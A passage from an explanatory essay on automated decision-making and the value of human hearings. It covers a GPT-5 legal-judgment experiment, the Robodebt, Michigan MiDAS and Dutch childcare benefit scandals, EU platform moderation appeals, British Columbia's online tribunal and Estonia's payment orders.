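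The doctors were not used to treating patients by typed chat, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The actors also had a script and nothing to lose. A real mother might be reluctant to tell a government program that her son attacks his siblings, in case it alerted someone who could take him away. But research on embarrassment and AI suggests she might find it easier to tell a machine than three strangers at a table. The hiring experiment in the Philippines gives some support to having a machine ask the questions and a human decide, though the extra job offers after AI interviews do not prove that the recruiters chose better.

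### Can a machine judge the answers?

More direct evidence about judging comes from *Silicon Formalism* (2026), in which Posner and Saran gave the language model GPT-5 a case that other researchers had already given to 61 US federal judges. A woman had been severely injured as a passenger in a friend's car, and a court had valued her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped compensation for such losses at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

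In half the versions, a fixed rule required applying the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others, a looser standard required applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 gave the answer the researchers counted as correct in all 200 runs, and the human judges did so 52 percent of the time. Sympathy did not significantly influence either.

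The judges were handicapped by having only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Some of their apparent mistakes may also have been deliberate. They applied the law without the cap in 69 percent of their cases, though the designers considered it correct in only 54 percent. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges were reluctant to deprive a badly injured woman of two-thirds of her damages. They also doubt that the looser standard has only one right answer. If it has more than one, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion, and the gap between them and the model is smaller than it looks.

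The result also depends on the model. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but two weaker models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, scored 50 percent. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study in which some earlier models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the legal questions when each was repeated. GPT-5 answered consistently in the car accident case, and newer models are even stronger. But running one model 200 times is more like asking one judge 200 times than asking 200 judges, so a blind spot in the model would harm everyone whose case falls into it.

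In the war crimes appeal, Posner and Saran had found a similar contrast using the older GPT-4o. When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, the model upheld it for the remorseful defendant in all 25 runs, whereas most of the human judges overturned it. His remorse made no difference even when the researchers told the model to take sympathy into account. In a benefits office, this tendency would be useful if it kept a claimant's accent from affecting the decision, but harmful if the model disregarded hardship that the rules required officials to consider.

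In both experiments, the researchers supplied the facts, so nobody had to discover that any were missing. A model that follows the law perfectly would still stop Joan's payment 200 times out of 200 if it had only her two printouts. To test whether a machine could replace the hearing and not just the judge, researchers could give it the boy's original file, including the school report, let it question his mother, and see whether it asks about the nights.

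## What happened when benefits were cut by automated systems?

Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands decided many thousands of real cases on records as incomplete as Joan's. Courts and official inquiries have since established much of what went wrong. A conversation with an official would have fixed some of it, but some of the officials lacked the power to help or did not want to.

### How Robodebt invented debts

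From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated debt-collection scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) explains how it worked. A program took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the program treated the person as having been overpaid.

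By law, however, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose Tom, a shop worker, earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. He then loses his job and spends the other thirteen fortnights on a benefit of $500 a fortnight, truthfully reporting that he earns nothing. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100 in a fortnight. Tom earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

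| Each fortnight from January to June | In fact | By averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he was due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit he received | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over thirteen fortnights the imaginary overpayment comes to $5,850, and the scheme's 10 percent penalty raises it to $6,435. Tom received $6,500 in all, so he would have to repay nearly all of a benefit he was fully entitled to. As in Joan's case, both records are accurate, but neither computer has a record of when he did the work. Employers had to tell the tax office only which financial year the wages belonged to.

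The government had compared these records for years without causing the same trouble. Glenn (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious. An officer would check the file, contact the person and, if that did not settle it, require the employer to supply details. Under the new scheme, the department planned about 783,000 reviews in one year. It could attempt so many because it stopped asking employers and left each person to prove the program wrong.

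People got a letter before the debt, so in theory they had a chance to explain, but the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that this chance was often worthless. According to the commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to force people to respond online. Some letters went to old addresses. Others asked about wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months.

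Even a truthful answer could create a debt. If Tom logged on and confirmed the $26,000 shown as his earnings for that year, the program would average the figure without warning him. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

Some people rang anyway, but Glenn found that they waited a long time on general enquiry lines and often reached staff who did not understand the system. The compliance officers, who might have understood it, had instructions to send callers back to the website. barnoldlaw's *Robodebt* (2022) quotes a claimant's evidence to a Senate committee about a phone call in which a staff member repeated the mistaken claim that the claimant's circumstances had changed: "my circumstances haven't changed. How do you fight that?"

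The error came to light several times before the government acted on it. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and by the end of 2016 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. Murphy puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, or nearly nine in ten.

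Some of these people had been overpaid, and it is unclear how much of the $1.763 billion they would have owed if their debts had been calculated properly. The Royal Commission found that even they could not get a clear account of what they owed or why.

### Accused of fraud in Michigan

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a computer system that decided who had been dishonest. According to Bridge Michigan, it was designed to operate without human oversight. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) acknowledges programming it to allow payments to stop when the agency received conflicting information about an important fact.

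A federal appeals court summarized the claimants' account in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to answer. Many never saw the questionnaire because it went to online accounts they had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and the system treated a failure to respond as fraud. The claimants also described "income spreading", in which the agency averaged a worker's wages over a three-month period, much as Robodebt would have averaged Tom's over a year.

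The agency could add a penalty of four times the overpayment, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The accused often did not know what they were supposed to have done. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state auditor found the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud.

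Data matching was a particularly bad way to find out whether someone had lied. It can show that two records differ, but a person who misread the form and a person who hid a second job may leave identical records. Asking claimants why they wrote what they did helps to tell these cases apart, but the questionnaire gave them no one to explain the mismatch to.

Lawsuits, critical audits and pressure from a member of Congress led the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to re-examine its fraud decisions. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the agency's automated system, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and the state reviewed some of them and found that 93 percent were wrong. The agency then turned to about 28,000 more cases. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency reported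 reversing 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year.

The rates differ so much partly because humans took part in some of the decisions. Robert Charette gave the final totals in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The computer alone made 40,195 findings of fraud, of which 85 percent were wrong. Employees were involved in another 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong. That is roughly 44,000 false accusations in total.

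Human involvement may have prevented many errors, although the agency did not assign cases at random and employees may have handled the clearer ones. But employees were a poor safeguard, since the fraud accusations they were involved in were still wrong 44 percent of the time. The totals also do not separate cases in which employees spoke to the claimant from those in which they only looked at the file. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people whose money it had seized.

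### Dutch officials who assumed the worst

In the Netherlands, humans took part throughout. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and from 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for risk. Officials then examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that the official who received a file knew it had been flagged as high-risk but not why.

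The authority often stopped the allowance first and asked for proof afterwards. It also applied an all-or-nothing rule. For example, a couple who received €12,000 in a year but could not prove that they had paid €300 of their own share of the childcare bill would have to repay the whole €12,000. According to DutchNews (2023), errors as minor as sending documents late led to demands for tens of thousands of euros, and parents could not appeal or apply for debt relief.

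Some parents did get to court, but it seldom helped them. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. One of its senior judges, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the court had long been unaware that the repayments were ruining families, because the tax authority always said it would arrange affordable instalments. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes him as saying "we were told a different story than actually happened". So the judges listened to these parents and had the power to help them, but believed the tax authority.

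The national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament gradually exposed the affair. In December 2020 a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives published *Unprecedented injustice*. The Associated Press quotes the report's conclusion that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could be enough to start a fraud investigation. The whole government resigned in January 2021.

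DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that at least 10,000 people were labelled as fraudsters, and the state promised each wronged family at least €30,000. Money could not repair all the harm, because the authorities had also removed hundreds of children from their parents' homes. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one couple who were still fighting to get their children back.

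### What a conversation could have fixed

Before 2015, officials asked people when they had worked and then phoned their employers. If an official had asked Tom and phoned the shop, they would have learned that he earned nothing while on benefits, and would probably have dropped the debt.

The government did not avoid the cost of staff by leaving people to use the website. The online system worked so badly that the department had to take on large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. Cost is the usual objection to phoning people instead. A twenty-minute call for each of the 783,000 planned reviews would have taken 261,000 hours, or about 150 officials working full time for a year. Many cases would have needed longer, so the total might be several times higher.

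A hearing would not have cleared everyone. Of the roughly 648,000 people in the Robodebt class action, about 202,000 had debts that were based largely on payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. Murphy thought their claims would probably fail, though a conversation might at least have given them an explanation.

The listener also needs to be free to act on the answer. Suppose Tom's old shop has closed and he has lost his payslips. An official might believe him, but under the scheme the program would still fill the gap with an average. A Dutch official could accept that a parent had made an innocent mistake over €300 and still have to apply the all-or-nothing rule. In both cases the fault is in the rule, and no fact about Tom or the parent can correct it.

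### Losing the caseworker

Many people never get as far as an explanation. In the Robodebt pilots of 2015, only about 40 percent of people responded to the department. The best evidence on the effects of withdrawing human contact comes from Indiana. From 2007, the state replaced local caseworkers with call centres and online forms, in some counties before others.

Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer compared these counties in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023). Within a year of the change, enrolment fell by 15 percent in food assistance, 24 percent in cash assistance and 4 percent in Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. The new system also lost documents and made other mistakes, so the loss of caseworkers may not explain the whole fall.

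Virginia Eubanks interviewed people who went through this for *Automating Inequality* (2018). She describes the case of Omega Young, who missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital with cancer. Young had called to say so, but the state cut off her cover for failing to cooperate. She died in March 2009, the day before she won her appeal. Indiana cancelled the contract that year and brought back some local, face-to-face help.

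Human contact can itself become an obstacle if the agency decides when it happens. Applicants for American food assistance must be interviewed, and those who miss the call can be denied even if they qualify. *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (2024), by Eric Giannella, Tatiana Homonoff and colleagues, describes a trial with about 65,000 applicants in Los Angeles. Some could phone for their interview when it suited them instead of waiting for the county to call. They were more likely than the others to complete the interview and to receive benefits. The interview was the same, so the improvement came from letting applicants choose the time.

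### Winning the case without changing the system

Robodebt claimants who appealed to an independent tribunal could win. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected income averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 decisions. That is about one decision for every 3,400 people who already had debts based on averaging in January. Few people were in a position to appeal, because the debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated.

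The department did not appeal against these decisions or change its practice. It corrected the debt of each claimant who won and kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher level of the tribunal, in public. According to *Like reading your own obituary* in The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that the department shielded the government from bad publicity by not appealing. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so later claimants could not cite them.

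The department could protect the scheme by conceding individual cases. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department's lawyers advised that averaging could not establish what she owed. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. This did nothing for other people with debts based on averaging. A court did not declare such a debt invalid until a further case, brought by Deanna Amato.

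Someone who investigates the whole system can also fail if they hear mainly from the agency. In a 2017 inquiry, Glenn drew on many complaints and criticised the letters and the phone service, but accepted that the debts were accurate based on the information the department had. Ministers then cited the inquiry for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry, and that another official had misled colleagues while the government was preparing the scheme in 2015.

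The class action that began in November 2019 led the government to cancel or refund the averaged debts, which 29 individual victories had not done. Nobody had to find an old payslip or persuade an official. This is the right remedy when the same mistake affects everyone, because asking 433,000 people to explain their work histories one by one would have repeated the unfairness.

But a collective remedy does not give each person a hearing. The first settlement, of $112 million, calculated each share from how much money the government had taken and how long it had kept it, so it could not account for other kinds of harm. Hundreds of people wrote to the court to object. Murphy noted that many described shame at being branded welfare cheats, and one mother wrote that her son had killed himself after a demand for money that she says he did not owe.

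In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a larger settlement in June 2026 that tries to do both. It provides up to $475 million in compensation, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered. Most can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment of how the debt affected them, which may include an interview with the administrator. An assessment can bring up to $50,000 for psychiatric injury alone. But the fixed payments should be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028, so people who want someone to consider their own story may wait almost a year and a half longer.

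The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more face-to-face help for vulnerable people and a clear way to seek review of automated decisions. It also recommended that the tribunal publish important rulings and that the agency bring them to senior officials' attention, so that one person's successful appeal could help others. According to Services Australia, which now runs the benefits system, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

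A similar failure had already begun elsewhere in the Australian system. From April 2022, the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel the benefits of jobseekers who had not met their obligations, so officials had to consider each person's circumstances. Nobody updated the computer system to allow for this. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the system had kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024, and that 964 people had lost their benefits unlawfully.

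## Do people need a human in small, high-volume disputes?

Joan's benefit pays her rent, so twenty minutes of an official's time is easy to justify. That time is harder to justify when a platform has deleted someone's photo or a customer wants a $300 refund from a shop. Such disputes usually matter less, and there are so many that a spoken hearing for everyone can seem impractical. Social media platforms and small-claims courts have tried cheaper substitutes.

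### From a deleted photo to an outside reviewer

Suppose Ana, a nurse in Spain, posts a photo that shows how to check a breast for lumps, and a program removes it as nudity. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, she can complain to the platform. The platform must reverse its decision if her complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that the photo broke neither the law nor the platform's terms. It must also send her a decision with reasons and tell her where she can take the dispute next. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces these rules.

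Under Article 20(6), "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The rule covers only the complaint, so a program can still delete Ana's photo on its own. (Data-protection law has separate rules on automated decisions.)

Article 20(6) leaves unclear how much the human has to do. On a strict reading, somebody must look at the photo and read Ana's explanation. On a looser one, staff could supervise a program that decides thousands of complaints and step in only in uncertain cases. Even the strict reading doesn't require anyone to speak to Ana or spend a minimum time on her case. The article therefore guarantees some human review, but Ana gets a human hearing only if the reviewer reads what she wrote and can act on it.

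If the platform rejects her complaint, Ana can go to an outside body certified by a national regulator. One is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the procedure. Ana fills in a short form for free. The centre's staff ask the platform for the photo, check whether the removal followed the platform's own rules, and tell both sides what they conclude. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow their conclusion.

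Few disputes go beyond the platforms' own complaint systems. Users had contested 165 million decisions through those systems, and the platforms had reversed about 30 percent of them, according to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed their results decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed 17.7 million at least in part, or 39 percent. Appeals Centre Europe received about 24,000 disputes in a whole year.

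So complaining often works, but the platforms' figures don't show whether human review is the reason. A second program might catch as many of the first one's mistakes as a person would. The figures also don't show that 39 percent of all removals are wrong, because people with good grounds are more likely to complain.

### Winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72 percent of them, the platform never supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. When its staff did see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. Combining the two groups would give users a success rate of 88 percent, but that figure would be misleading because most of those wins were defaults.

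The problem is worst for people who have lost a whole account, and with it their contacts, their photos and sometimes their income. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but received the content in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35 percent of those.

A user who wins by default at Appeals Centre Europe has not had a hearing, because nobody at the centre has seen the post. The platform can also ignore the decision. The centre gets messages every week from users who are frustrated by this, though most of them presumably want their account back more than they want a hearing.

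The system can work well when a platform cooperates. In December 2025 a photographer from Czechia disputed the removal of an artistic nude from Facebook. The centre's reviewers saw that the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. The same wait would have made the result useless to someone advertising a Christmas concert. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision.

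Platforms also ignore many decisions. Three civil society groups won more than two-thirds of over 1,000 disputes about posts the platforms had left up, mostly alleged hate speech. The centre knows of only a handful of these decisions that the platforms have acted on. Its reviewers are human, qualified and independent, but they have no power over the outcome, much like the sympathetic call-centre worker who can't restart Joan's payment.

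### Does an appeal feel fairer than no appeal?

The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020), tested several forms of appeal against automated moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made people feel more in control or rate the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy.

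One explanation is that the appeals were futile. *AppealMod* (2023), which describes a system for reducing moderators' work on appeals, points out that the cases were hypothetical and that nothing participants wrote could change the bad result. But in the 1990 workload experiment, speaking too late to change anything still made the procedure seem fairer to students. Those students spoke to an experimenter who listened, whereas participants in the moderation experiment wrote an appeal in an online study. Perhaps people who write to a platform don't feel heard unless somebody shows that they have read the appeal. No experiment has compared the two directly, and these studies differed in many other ways.

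Vaccaro and colleagues also read what people wrote. People objected to the decisions, and also to the system's inconsistency, to automation and to the whole purpose of moderating content. A reviewer whose only task is to decide whether a photo breaks the nudity rule cannot address most of these objections.

Other people have the opposite problem and don't know what to say. *AppealMod* recommends a structured form that lists the facts moderators will consider. This would help Ana, who might otherwise write about free speech when the platform's rules have an exception for health education. The platform could also use a language model to ask her what the photo was for.

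Platforms' appeals have sometimes given users little chance to be heard. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) describes how Twitter users who were locked out over a tweet could delete it and return within hours, or appeal and wait for days. They had 280 characters to make their case, and Twitter did not explain why it rejected an appeal. Users who needed their accounts for work had a strong reason to delete the tweet even if they had broken no rule. In *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok content*, Carolina Are studied activists, sex educators and others who had lost posts or accounts, and found that the two platforms' automated appeals left room for discrimination, fraud and scams.

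### Which human?

Adding a human may not help much if people think poorly of that human. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 American Facebook users real posts on subjects such as vaccination and racism. Each participant saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. Their answers to five questions about each decision-maker, such as whether it could be trusted, gave it a legitimacy score between 5 and 25.

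The expert panel scored 1.81 points higher than the algorithm and 1.68 points higher than the jury. Contractors, who do much of the human moderation on large platforms, scored between the experts and the algorithm, but the study was too small to distinguish them from either. Participants also chose which of the four they thought was most trustworthy and which was most impartial.

| Decision-maker | Most trustworthy | Most impartial |
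|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 28% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 51% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 18% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 9% |

Many participants feared that a contractor working alone would follow personal beliefs, and 42 percent said in some form that groups were more trustworthy or impartial than single moderators. The human-AI fairness gap found in the courtroom stories may not extend to moderation, because the human in those stories was a judge. People may prefer a judge to an algorithm but see little benefit in review by a stranger who has a few seconds for each post.

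Agreement with the decision mattered more than who made it. Each step towards agreement added about 1.87 points to the legitimacy score, slightly more than the gap between the experts and the algorithm. The study may exaggerate this, because Pan and colleagues deliberately chose posts that divided opinion. Their participants were also bystanders, who had lost nothing and had no explanation to give.

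### Ten minutes for everyone

If every user who complained could talk to a human for ten minutes, the 45.3 million complaints from the second half of 2025 would have taken 7.55 million hours, or 15.1 million hours a year at that rate. If a full-time employee works 1,740 hours a year, the platforms would need about 8,700 people. They would need about 12,100 if we include another 17.8 million complaints that Google Search reported without giving their results.

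Ten minutes is short, however, because the reviewer also has to look at the post, check the rule and write down reasons, and some users will miss their appointment. At thirty minutes per complaint, the platforms would need between 26,000 and 36,000 people who together speak all the languages of the EU. At €30 an hour, this would cost between €1.4 billion and €1.9 billion a year. More people, including spammers with plenty of time, might also complain if they could speak to someone.

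This would be very expensive, but not impossible for an industry that includes some of the world's richest companies. A better objection is that many of the conversations would be pointless. Anyone who looked carefully at the Czech photographer's picture could see the blurring, so the photographer needed a competent reviewer more than a conversation. Talking helps when the meaning of a post depends on something outside it, for example when a user has repeated a racist insult to report it.

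Talking to everyone would take far less staff time if it were limited to people who have already complained once and lost. Ten minutes for each of the 24,000 disputes that reached Appeals Centre Europe would take 4,000 hours a year, the work of two to three people. The centre could afford to phone everyone even if its caseload grew tenfold. The caseload may well grow, since the centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. But a call would help only people who know the centre exists, and the centre complains that platforms do too little to tell them. It would also be of little use while platforms withhold the disputed posts and ignore the centre's decisions.

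### A tribunal that mostly reads

The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, has handled disputes online since 2016, including claims for up to C$5,000. It starts with a free program, the Solution Explorer, which asks people about their problem and gives them legal information. If they make a claim, the two sides can negotiate online, and a human case manager then tries to help them agree. If that fails, they upload their evidence and arguments, and a human tribunal member decides.

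The member usually decides from written arguments and sometimes holds a video hearing, so people are heard by a human but mostly don't speak to one. Most small claims end without a decision on the arguments, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*. Of the 4,715 small claims that the tribunal closed that year, 47 percent ended in agreement or withdrawal and 23 percent in a final decision. In another 22 percent, the tribunal decided against someone who had not responded or had broken its rules.

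Agreements and withdrawals are hard to interpret when the tribunal counts them together. Many people withdraw because the other side has paid, but others may have given up. Similarly, only a quarter of Solution Explorer uses led to a claim, which the tribunal takes as a sign that many people solved their problem on their own. Some probably did, and others probably decided that pursuing it wasn't worth the trouble.

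The share of small claims that ended in default or non-compliance had fallen from 39 percent in 2018/2019. That would be a real achievement if it lasted, but it may not have. The Civil Resolution Tribunal closed 548 small claims in one month of 2026, and 190 of them (35 percent) ended that way. A single month can be unusual, especially if staff are clearing a backlog of easy cases.

The tribunal has also become much slower. HiiL's *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022) gives a median of 57 days to resolve a small claim. By 2024/2025 the median was 198 days and the average 250. The tribunal attributes the delay to claims rising faster than its budget. In England and Wales, half of the small claims that went to trial in late 2025 got there within 36 weeks, or about 253 days, according to the UK government's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly*. The figures are not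 strictly comparable because the Canadian ones include uncontested claims, which make the tribunal look faster than it is for people who want a decision. Moving the procedure online has therefore not obviously saved those people any time.

### Whether the users felt heard

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's 2024/2025 survey, 80 percent of participants said the tribunal treated them fairly throughout, and 51 percent said it handled their dispute in a timely way. "A chance to explain their side" was one of the most common themes in their positive comments. People seem to notice human contact even in an online procedure. In January 2026, one person said it was easy to reach a human by telephone, and in April another wrote of feeling "valued and respected". In the tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) for August, someone asked for "more person to person contact".

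These surveys are weak evidence. Only 4 percent of the people invited in 2024/2025 replied, and 71 percent of respondents had brought the claim themselves. Nobody asked them directly whether they felt heard. The tribunal also invited people in contested cases while it was still preparing those cases for a decision. The 80 percent figure therefore does not measure how people felt after a tribunal member had read their arguments and rejected them, which is when a fair procedure seems to matter most.

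Court challenges show more clearly when a written process is not enough. In one condominium dispute, the owners' association wanted an owner to undo some alterations, and the owner replied that the association's president had authorised them. The tribunal decided against the owner without a spoken hearing. In 2024 the province's Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that when people represent themselves, the tribunal must actively consider whether they need a spoken hearing, even if they haven't asked. The court also found that the tribunal should have noticed from the evidence that a previous owner had made some of the alterations, and asked about it.

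The same court was less demanding in a dispute over a ceiling repair. The homeowner had refused to let the contractor's expert inside, and the tribunal relied on the homeowner's expert. The contractor argued that this was unfair, but had never asked the tribunal to order an inspection. The court held that the tribunal did not have to order one on its own initiative, partly because it is meant to be quick, cheap and informal. So the tribunal must consider asking questions the parties have missed, but it does not have to investigate everything for them.

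More spoken hearings would take less time than the tribunal's backlog suggests. A one-hour video hearing for each of the 1,081 small claims that reached a final decision would take less than one person's working year, and the tribunal had 18 full-time members. Preparation and scheduling could easily double or triple that time. Even so, the tribunal could offer a conversation to everyone whose claim reaches a final decision, because most claims never get that far.

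### Estonia's robot judge

People who think small claims should go to machines often point to Estonia. In March 2019, the magazine *Wired* reported that the Estonian government was designing a "robot judge". Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* repeated the story, adding that the system would decide claims of less than €7,000 and that the losing side could appeal to a human. Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* later described the software as already "developed and piloted".

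None of this was true. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading and wrote that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project, "or even an ambition". The ministry was looking for ways to reduce the courts' administrative work and planned to automate one simple procedure, the order for payment.

Estonia now has a partly automated version of that procedure, described in the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026). A creditor owed up to €8,000 applies online, and a program prepares a payment order from the information the parties supplied. Humans check matters such as whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the debtor has received the documents. The order can be enforced like a judgment. The official description does not expressly state that the first decision is partly automated.

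The program issues an order when nobody has disputed the debt, so it does not weigh one person's story against another's, as most people imagine a robot judge doing. A debtor who objects can have the claim considered in ordinary proceedings. Estonia's chief justice, Villu Kõve, suggested in 2020 that AI might handle some standard matters from beginning to end, so that "the human dimension only comes into play in disputes or appeals". The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles contested cases, but a human has to issue the award.

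Even without a robot judge, Estonia's procedure can do harm, because it can be unclear why a debtor hasn't replied. The debt may be real, or the letter may have gone to an old address, as some Robodebt letters did. The more easily a court can turn silence into an enforceable order, the more important it is that someone checks the reason for the silence.

### Cheaper justice, for whom?

The best argument for machine hearings in small disputes is that most people with a small claim never get a hearing. HiiL lists fees of $125 to file a claim with the Canadian tribunal and $100 for a decision, though people on low incomes can have them waived. A tenant who is sure that his landlord wrongly kept $400 of his deposit will probably let the money go if he faces fees like these and a wait of six months or more.

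Suppose 1,000 tenants have equally good claims. If 50 of them go to a human tribunal that gets 90 percent of cases right, 45 get their money back. If a machine offers a free hearing within a week, and 400 tenants use it, 300 get their money back even if it wrongly rejects a quarter of them. Each hearing is worse, but many more tenants receive what they are owed. It would be odd to leave Leo without his $400 on the grounds that only a human can hear him properly.

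But landlords and lenders can use a cheap procedure too. Suppose a lender has bought 1,000 old debts of $400 each, and 200 of the supposed borrowers owe nothing. At present it isn't worth suing them. If suing becomes free, the lender can file all 1,000 claims in an afternoon. If a third of the borrowers never respond, about 67 people who owe nothing will receive an order to pay. They did not choose the automated procedure, and without it the lender would not have sued them.

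The argument from access is therefore much stronger for people who bring claims than for people who have to answer them. Courts already have this problem. England and Wales produced 297,000 civil judgments in the last quarter of 2025, while only 13,000 claims went to trial. An automated system could help if it got more people to respond, by asking simple questions in their own language at any hour, but it would make the problem worse if it only processed claims faster.

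Critics also object that automating small disputes would give poorer people worse justice. Courts usually decide which disputes are small by the amount of money involved, but $400 may be a month's food for Leo and a restaurant bill for his landlord. If small claims go to machines and large ones to judges, a machine will decide some of the most serious disputes of poor people's lives. The relational theory strengthens this objection, because people who know that others get a human may take the machine as a sign of their own lower standing.

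Defenders can reply that without the automated system, Leo would get no hearing at all. That is true today, but partly because of how governments choose to spend money. British Columbia's tribunal costs about C$2,109 for each dispute it closes, and its delays grew when funding did not keep up with claims. A government with a cheap automated system might let the human service shrink further, much as Indiana replaced its caseworkers with call centres and online forms. Whether the critics are right therefore depends on whether the system adds hearings for people like Leo or replaces those that others already have.

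Some human contact takes little enough staff time to keep in any case. In 2024/2025 the Civil Resolution Tribunal made 1,009 default decisions against people who had not responded. It cancelled 73 default or non-compliance decisions on request, generally because the person had never received the notice. A ten-minute phone call before each default decision would have taken 168 hours, about a month's work for one employee. Many people would not have picked up, but some would have learned that someone was suing them.

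## What do victims gain from being heard in court?

People who bring small claims usually want their money back, so it is hard to tell how much they also want to be heard. Crime victims are a better test. In many countries they can tell the court what the crime did to them, usually just before sentencing, but they do not decide the verdict or the punishment.

Victims are usually heard through a victim impact statement, a written or spoken account of the physical, emotional and financial harm they suffered. England and Wales introduced their version in 2001 (Rock, 2024, *Victim Personal Statements*). Some victims make a statement even when it can hardly affect the sentence. Canadian law fixes the punishment for first-degree murder at life imprisonment, yet Law360 Canada's *Victim impact statements, sentencing* found a statement at nearly every sentencing for that crime. Some victims speak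 because they want acknowledgement, hope to heal or hope the offender will apologise. But prosecutors may also encourage families to speak, and some families may be thinking of a parole hearing decades later.

### Speaking is not a cure

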